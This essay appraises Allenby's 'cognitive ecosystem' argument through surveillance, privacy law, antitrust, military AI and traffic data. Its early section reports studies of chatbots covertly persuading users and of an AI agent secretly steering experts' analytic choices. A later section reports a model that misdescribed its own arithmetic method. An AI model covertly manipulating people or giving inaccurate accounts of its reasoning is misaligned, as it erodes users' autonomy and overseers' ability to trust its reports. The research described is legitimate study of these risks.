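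All these experiments tested open persuasion, in which people knew that someone was making a case. Reflexive control has to be hidden, because people who notice the controller no longer regard the decision as their own. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is therefore more relevant here. The researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups and followed them for eight weeks. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation.

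| | Change in standard deviations | Change in support for the policy item |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

Part of the difference is probably due to exposure. People do not often discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so the covert version had to wait for the subject to come up, while the open conversation was entirely about it. A real propagandist faces the same problem, because raising the subject more often makes the persuasion less covert. Simon thinks that being persuasive is easy, but that getting people's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. The estimate he cites suggests that AI makes persuasion cheaper but hardly gives campaigners a new kind of power. It puts the cost of AI persuasion at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost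 of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

The experiment covers only part of reflexive control. The chatbot argued against what people already believed, whereas a skilled controller exploits existing beliefs and may only want to provoke an action, as with the fake radio conversation in Moscow, which did not change anybody's politics.

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, found much stronger hidden influence in a different setting. They asked 50 experts in causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates causes from coincidences, to analyze data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. Unknown to the experts, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favored on several decisions. The experts followed the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half rated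 the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices.

This is close to the Soviet definition, because someone else had fixed the preferred choice, and the experts made it voluntarily and thought of the result as theirs. But it differs from the political case in important ways, since the experts had asked the agent for help, probably had no strong feelings about the options, and could reasonably have chosen either one. When the agent favored a particular final recommendation, the effect was 17 percentage points and not statistically clear. The two experiments suggest that hidden influence works much better on people who have delegated a judgment to a machine than on people who already hold a political opinion. Allenby's worry becomes more serious as people delegate more, but much more so for decisions at work than for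 the elections he wrote about.

So far there is little sign of mass steering outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had a superhuman means of persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. Russia is still interested, and the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, traces Russia's current "cognitive warfare" back to reflexive control. But Chatham House, the British foreign affairs institute, notes that most of the personal details in Russia's threatening messages to Ukrainian soldiers in 2022 were out of date, and that Russia's misunderstanding of the war undermined some of its campaigns. These failures fit the Soviet theory, in which a controller who misjudges the opponent's filter cannot predict the opponent's decision.

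### China's social credit system

Allenby calls social credit "a cognitive ecosystem application par excellence." As he describes it, the system combines data on everything from jaywalking to unpaid debts into "a single numerical score" of how trustworthy a citizen is. He writes that where the system operates, the score determines whether a person can board trains and planes, get a loan or go to college, and even which dating sites they can use and which friends they can have.

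China has no such national score. Jeremy Daum, a Yale researcher who runs the website China Law Translate, has said so since well before Allenby's essay. Vincent Brussee, who studied the system at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, reached much the same conclusion in his 2023 book *Social Credit*. Both describe a loose collection of government records, blacklists and local experiments, much of it aimed at companies that break regulations rather than citizens' private lives.

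Most of what Allenby lists existed, but in separate schemes. The travel bans come from a Supreme People's Court list of people who refuse to obey court judgments, usually by not paying debts. They cannot buy plane or high-speed train tickets or send their children to expensive private schools. The connection with dating sites came from Sesame Credit, a voluntary commercial score run by an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. Some towns gave residents points for good behavior, most famously Rongcheng, where everyone started with 1,000. Allenby describes these schemes as a single system, but a person could have a high Sesame score and still be on the court's blacklist.

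Chinese authorities have since moved toward standardizing these schemes rather than creating a universal score. In December 2020 China's cabinet, the State Council, told local governments that penalties for untrustworthy behavior needed a basis in law or central policy, because some had been punishing people for trivial offenses. The government published a draft national social credit law in 2022. It had not passed by March 2025, when the Communist Party and the State Council issued 23 measures for improving the system, including clearer rules for blacklists and for how people and companies can repair their records.

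Allenby says that the system is in its early stages and that it is "not yet clear how competently" China will build it. His strongest claim, that "an effective and well-designed" system would be the greatest challenge to pluralistic government since the Enlightenment began, is about a system that might exist, so evidence about the real one cannot refute it. He should have kept this caution in the next paragraph, where he describes an actual rivalry between a divided America and a "social-credit-system-powered China" and says that the Chinese are using the new technology well.

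### The comparison with the Stasi

Allenby argues that social credit solves authoritarian governments' old problem of knowing what people are doing and thinking before discontent becomes dangerous. For comparison, he says the Stasi, the East German secret police, had 90,000 employees, 170,000 unofficial collaborators and a budget of about a billion dollars a year to watch some 16 million people. That is one employee or collaborator for every 62 inhabitants, and about $62 per inhabitant a year. (Allenby calls the collaborators full-time, but most were ordinary people with other jobs.) At the same rates, China would need about 23 million employees and collaborators and close to $90 billion a year to watch its 1.4 billion people.

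These numbers help explain why a government would want to automate surveillance, but they do not show that China has done so cheaply. Allenby calls social credit "far cheaper and potentially more effective," but gives no cost for it. The two systems also do different jobs. The Stasi opened letters and recruited informants in churches and workplaces to find out what people thought, while a list of people who ignore court judgments contains no such information. The Stasi's information also did not save the East German government in 1989.

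China has other systems that fit Allenby's argument better. In Xinjiang, the police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits and flags people for investigation. Human Rights Watch reverse engineered its police app in 2019 and found that unusual electricity use or a habit of avoiding the front door could attract attention. Here a state does use linked machines to perceive, remember and decide. But the system also relies on large numbers of police and local officials to stop people, visit homes and enter data, so it is poor evidence that control now takes few resources. Its power over people comes from the threat of detention, which is not a new way of designing identity.

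The health codes that China introduced during the pandemic came closer to the single score that Allenby imagined. A color on people's phones determined whether they could travel or enter a building. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou turned red the codes of more than 1,300 bank customers, many of whom had been planning to protest about their frozen savings. The trick kept people away for a while, but it was so obvious that it caused a national scandal, and the city punished five officials. That November, people in several large cities protested against the pandemic restrictions. Despite all these systems, the government did not prevent the protests, and it dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

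Censorship is the best candidate for a system that shapes what people want. In a 2019 study, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free software for getting around China's internet controls. About half never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on foreign news sites that the government blocks. These students were freely doing what the censors wanted, though they had the means to do otherwise. But their lack of interest was fairly shallow. Chen and Yang rewarded some of them for reading foreign news for a few months, and those students kept reading after the rewards stopped, learned more about politics and became more critical of the government.

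## How Allenby would govern it, and the objections

Allenby spends one paragraph of the 2021 essay on what people should do about the cognitive ecosystem, but his reasoning runs through the rest. Engineers, companies and governments mostly see local conditions and pursue local goals, and an action that makes sense locally can do harm elsewhere. Technology also changes faster than laws, institutions and cultures, so a rule may take effect after the problem has changed. Allenby concludes that governments should continue "incremental responses to immediate problems" while making people and institutions more agile and adaptable in the long run. He thinks both efforts require embracing the ecosystem and trying to work within it.

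If sensible local measures often harm the whole system, a long series of them could do a lot of damage. The political scientist Charles Lindblom made the best defense of small steps in 1959. He argued that officials cannot foresee the results of large reforms, so they do better to change a little, see what happens and correct it. But this works only if somebody notices the harm, and Allenby thinks almost nobody is watching the whole system.

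### How the remedies changed

In 2011, Allenby and Sarewitz were fairly hopeful. They thought nobody could foresee the effects of a Level III system, but that democracies already had civil commitments "designed to mediate uncertainty and disagreement." Institutions could build on these by involving people with more varied worldviews, imagining more possible futures and learning continually. Their models were farmers who hedge against an uncertain climate, aircraft carriers that build constant improvement into their operations, and companies that plan for several scenarios.

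By 2017 Allenby was writing about an attack, and his remedies were more specific. In Issues in Science and Technology, he called for restoring faith in quality journalism in the near term. In the long term, he wanted a new version of the American Dream, which would mean facing problems such as poor economic mobility, racial tension and intolerance of immigrants. He thought national politics too "degraded and ineffective" to lead this, so he looked to states, cities and private companies for agility.

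Two years later Allenby had dropped most of this. He argued that good policy would be impossible until people recognized the new infrastructure. Because the system was global and adaptive, he put the chance that national or local regulation would work as intended at "very low." His post for the Center for Law, Science and Innovation is harsher. In it he lists antitrust and the "increasingly obsolete Constitutional idea of free speech" among the old frameworks that leaders were wrongly turning to, and calls the retreat to past truths increasingly unethical.

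Allenby's preference for agility hardly changed over the decade, but his trust in liberal institutions declined. He treated them as the foundation in 2011, thought they needed renewal in 2017, and saw them as part of the problem by the time of the post. In the essay, he partly retreats from that position by approving incremental measures. He also never reconciles his faith in cities and states with his doubts about local regulation. Perhaps he thinks a city can adapt to the ecosystem but cannot control it.

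In both the article and the post, Allenby compares the new system to Standard Oil, which he argues the government could not have regulated with the rules for a local coal supplier. The history only partly supports him. Congress did need a new law, the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, and the Supreme Court used it to break up the company in 1911. But the act also shows that an old law can apply to new industries, because it is short and general, and American prosecutors still use it against technology companies.

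### Does European privacy law help China?

Allenby's main example of a sensible local rule with bad wider effects is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union privacy law that took effect in 2018. He grants that it protects privacy in Europe, but argues that globally it "serves primarily to restrict the data available" to Western AI. In his view, this gives a significant advantage to China, which has no such scruples and gets a vast flow of data from social credit.

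Even if this is true, it is an odd example, because Allenby is supposed to be showing how a local action harms the whole system. A Western loss that is a Chinese gain harms only one side, and by treating it as harm to the system, he stops analyzing the system as an engineer and sides with the West.

There is good evidence that the GDPR reduced the use of data. In a 2024 working paper, the economist Mert Demirer and colleagues used records from a large cloud-computing provider and found that European companies cut their data storage by 26% and their data processing by 15% relative to similar American companies. The law has also delayed AI training. Meta postponed training on Europeans' public posts in June 2024, after the Irish regulator asked it to wait, and went ahead in May 2025, after a German court declined to stop it.

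It is less clear that this held back Western AI. American companies do most of their work outside Europe, and language models learn mainly from text and code, which a list of people with unpaid debts can't replace. Allenby's argument works better for surveillance technology. Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found in a 2023 study that Chinese facial recognition companies produced more commercial software after winning police contracts that came with a lot of data than after winning ones that came with little. But China also restricts what companies can do with personal data, including through its Personal Information Protection Law, passed in August 2021, a few months after the essay appeared. The law still leaves the state wide powers.

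American companies still make the strongest models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to match the scores of the best proprietary ones. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Other estimates of the gap are somewhat larger. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3, from China's Z.ai, first among open models in cybersecurity.

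These comparisons are between open and closed models, so they only roughly measure the gap between the two countries. They suggest that any advantage the GDPR gave China was too small to put China ahead, but they cannot rule out an advantage. Without the law, the American lead might be longer or the same, and the two countries differ in many other ways, such as their access to advanced chips.

European governments have partly come to share Allenby's concern. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, and member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The member states rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data but accepted easier rules for AI training. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), their text would let companies use personal data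 to develop and run AI without consent if they had a "legitimate interest." AI companies often rely on this ground already, though its use for training has been legally contested. The changes are not yet law, and the European Parliament does not expect to settle its own position until February 2027.

### Antitrust and social media

Allenby also claims that antitrust "won't stop the ill effects of social media from fragmenting society." Nobody has been able to test this directly. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp, but in November 2025 a federal judge ruled that the agency had not proved Meta was a monopoly, so there was no breakup to study.

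The indirect evidence mostly favors Allenby. When the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, their views on political issues became less polarized, but they also knew less about the news. In a 2023 study, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed more than 23,000 Facebook users about a third fewer posts from like-minded sources and found no measurable effect on polarization. But in a 2025 experiment on X, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reduced polarization by showing people fewer hostile political posts for ten days, which warmed their feelings toward the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

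So what people see on social media seems to matter a little, and a breakup would not by itself change what they see. Two companies competing for attention might show people as much hostile material as one, or more. This is still a weak objection to antitrust, because antitrust exists to limit the power of companies and can be worth having even if it leaves this other problem unsolved.

### Must experts understand military AI?

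In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended five ethical principles for military AI. As Allenby describes one of them, technical experts must be able to understand what an AI system is doing and how. He thought this "may well be doomed from the start," because AI is most useful where events are too complex or too fast for people to follow, and because each AI is only part of a larger system. (The phrase is in the 2019 article and the later post, but he left the whole example out of the 2021 essay.)

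The board asked for less than Allenby suggests. Its principle called for an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, how people develop it and how it operates, and for auditable data sources and design methods. Engineers can meet much of that standard without following every calculation.

They can also follow more of the calculations than Allenby expected. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it answered questions. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first represented Texas and then arrived at Austin. When it added two numbers, it estimated the rough size of the answer and worked out the last digit separately, but it described its method to the user as carrying the one, the method taught in school. An expert who trusted that explanation would have been wrong,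 but could have found the error with the right tools. The researchers' method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which is far from a full understanding, but the project does not look doomed.

In the post for the Center for Law, Science and Innovation, Allenby allows that understanding "may be feasible for local and bounded AIs." He now bases his argument on the wider ecosystem, some of whose functions may be beyond "an individual human brain" even in principle. But by his own theory, an individual brain is the wrong standard. Just as Hutchins's sailors found the ship's position together, a group of researchers with good software could understand a system that none of them understands alone.

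If nobody can understand a particular weapon, Allenby takes that as a reason to doubt the principle, but the Pentagon could take it as a reason not to use the weapon. Choosing between these responses requires weighing the weapon's military value against the risk of an error that nobody can explain, which Allenby does not attempt.

### Who is building it?

The most important objection to Allenby's remedies came from the Carnegie Mellon professor, whose reply *Issues in Science and Technology* printed in Summer 2021. The professor was probably Eswaran Subrahmanian, the only person listed in Carnegie Mellon's *Courtesy, Affiliated, and Other Faculty* with the exact title printed with the reply. The professor agreed that complex systems fail in ways their designers do not foresee, but asked, "Who is building them?" In China it is the Communist Party, which wants to shape how people think. Elsewhere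 it is mainly large technology companies, which want profit. Both concentrate data and the power to process it in a few places.

On this view, the danger is that communities lose the ability to think for themselves. The reply gives the decline of local newspapers as an example, and there is some evidence that this decline matters. Joshua Darr, Matthew Hitt and Johanna Dunaway found in 2018 that fewer voters split their votes between the parties where a local newspaper had closed. The professor warned that if Americans lose their local democratic experiments, their country will end up no different from China, except that it will rule by "unconscious subjugation" instead of fear. Institutions must therefore check the concentration of power while still letting people use the global system.

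Allenby writes about an ecosystem that nobody controls, so he recommends adapting to it. But if a few companies and governments control much of it, adapting may mean accepting whatever they choose. The professor invokes Louis Brandeis, the Supreme Court justice who opposed big business and valued the states as laboratories for new policies. Allenby would have agreed about the states in 2017, when he looked to them and to cities, but in 2021 he says little about either the states or big business.

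The reply does not name an institution that could do the checking, and it may underestimate how much local use the technology allows. In the introduction to Mozilla's report, chief technology officer Raffi Krikorian describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, under a license that keeps the recordings with the communities that made them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. But local groups depend on what others release. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open models and found that none came with the full account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

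### What agility asks of a legislator

A legislator cannot tell from "be agile" which bill to support. The advice is also hard to prove wrong, because anyone can say afterward that the countries that succeeded were the agile ones. And it does not separate good governments from bad ones. Allenby writes that social credit, which he sees as a rival to pluralism, helps governments make "rapid, adaptive responses in a shifting environment." Courts, public consultation and votes slow a government down, and they are partly meant to.

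His best answer is that he is advising on how to build institutions, which should choose policies as they learn. *Infrastructure and the cognitive ecosystem* (2023), which he wrote with Mikhail Chester, a civil engineer at Arizona State, helps his case by defining agility as the ability to keep functioning when the future does not resemble the past, and flexibility as the ability to meet changing demands. A legislator could apply these definitions by giving laws review dates, letting regulators update technical standards, or trying a rule in one region first. The 2021 essay does not state what the agility is for, but the democratic commitments of 2011 would provide a purpose.

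The GDPR negotiations show why Allenby worries about speed. European institutions will have taken about fifteen months just to reach their opening positions, five times as long as Kimi's lag behind the best proprietary models. But European data protection law has also adapted without new legislation. It has used the idea of legitimate interest since 1995, and companies and judges have applied that idea to AI training. A broad rule that courts and regulators can interpret may cope with change better than a detailed one that legislators have to keep rewriting.

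### Roads that only Google can see

Chester and Allenby's article also contains the most concrete application of the idea, which is to road traffic. A transportation agency monitors traffic through cameras and sensors under the pavement, which cover only part of the network. Google and Apple get data from millions of phones. Their mapping apps detect congestion as it forms, use AI to predict more of it and reroute drivers. The companies also decide what to aim for, such as shorter trips or lower fuel use. They increasingly determine how people use roads that the agency still owns.

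Chester and Allenby expect the same in other services as digital systems connect them. For example, a water company can run its treatment plant, and cars can charge, when the grid has power to spare. Each agency then depends on systems it does not run. But many agencies still gather the information that seemed important when they were founded decades ago. Chester and Allenby call the resulting gap "decoupling" and warn that newcomers will take more control from agencies that let it grow.

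This version is easier to test than the one in the 2021 essay. The tipping point now comes when institutions' ways of gathering knowledge can no longer keep up, which one could measure by comparing how much of a road network the agency and the mapping company can each monitor. This version also weakens Allenby's older claim that everyone sees only a part, because Chester and Allenby themselves say the mapping companies have an overview of traffic that nobody else has. But those companies answer to shareholders and customers rather than the town, which is close to the complaint from Carnegie Mellon.

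Governments still have some control. In January 2018 the borough of Leonia, New Jersey, closed about 60 streets to nonresidents at rush hour because apps were sending drivers through it on their way to the George Washington Bridge. A judge struck down the measure later that year because the borough had not obtained the state's approval. Leonia could change the apps' routes by closing its streets, but this could push the traffic onto streets elsewhere. The case illustrates Allenby's idea of a local rule that harms the whole better than the GDPR does, and it was resolved in an ordinary way, by a higher level of government with the power to block the rule.

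Chester and Allenby recommend that agencies:

- scan the horizon for technologies that could change their work
- practice horizontal governance, working across organizations as well as up and down their own hierarchy
- commit to adapting continually
- design for "loose fit," so that parts of the organization can easily be rearranged

They think an agency may succeed by building agreement about a service instead of trying to control it. They also want engineering schools to regularly review everything in the curriculum and decide whether to keep or drop it, and to bring AI and cybersecurity into every course.

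These are more useful instructions than "be agile," but they have drawbacks that the article does not discuss. Spare capacity and frequent reorganization cost money. Shared control can make it hard to say who is responsible when a bridge fails or the water is unsafe. The article is a perspective piece with no new data, so it cannot show that agencies organized this way do better.

A more direct remedy for agencies that cannot see their own traffic is to get the data. Since 2014 Waze, a navigation company that Google owns, has run a program that gives governments drivers' reports of accidents and congestion in exchange for information about road closures. The program is voluntary, and Waze decides what to share. A legislator could write a bill to make such sharing compulsory, but Chester and Allenby do not consider whether a government should.
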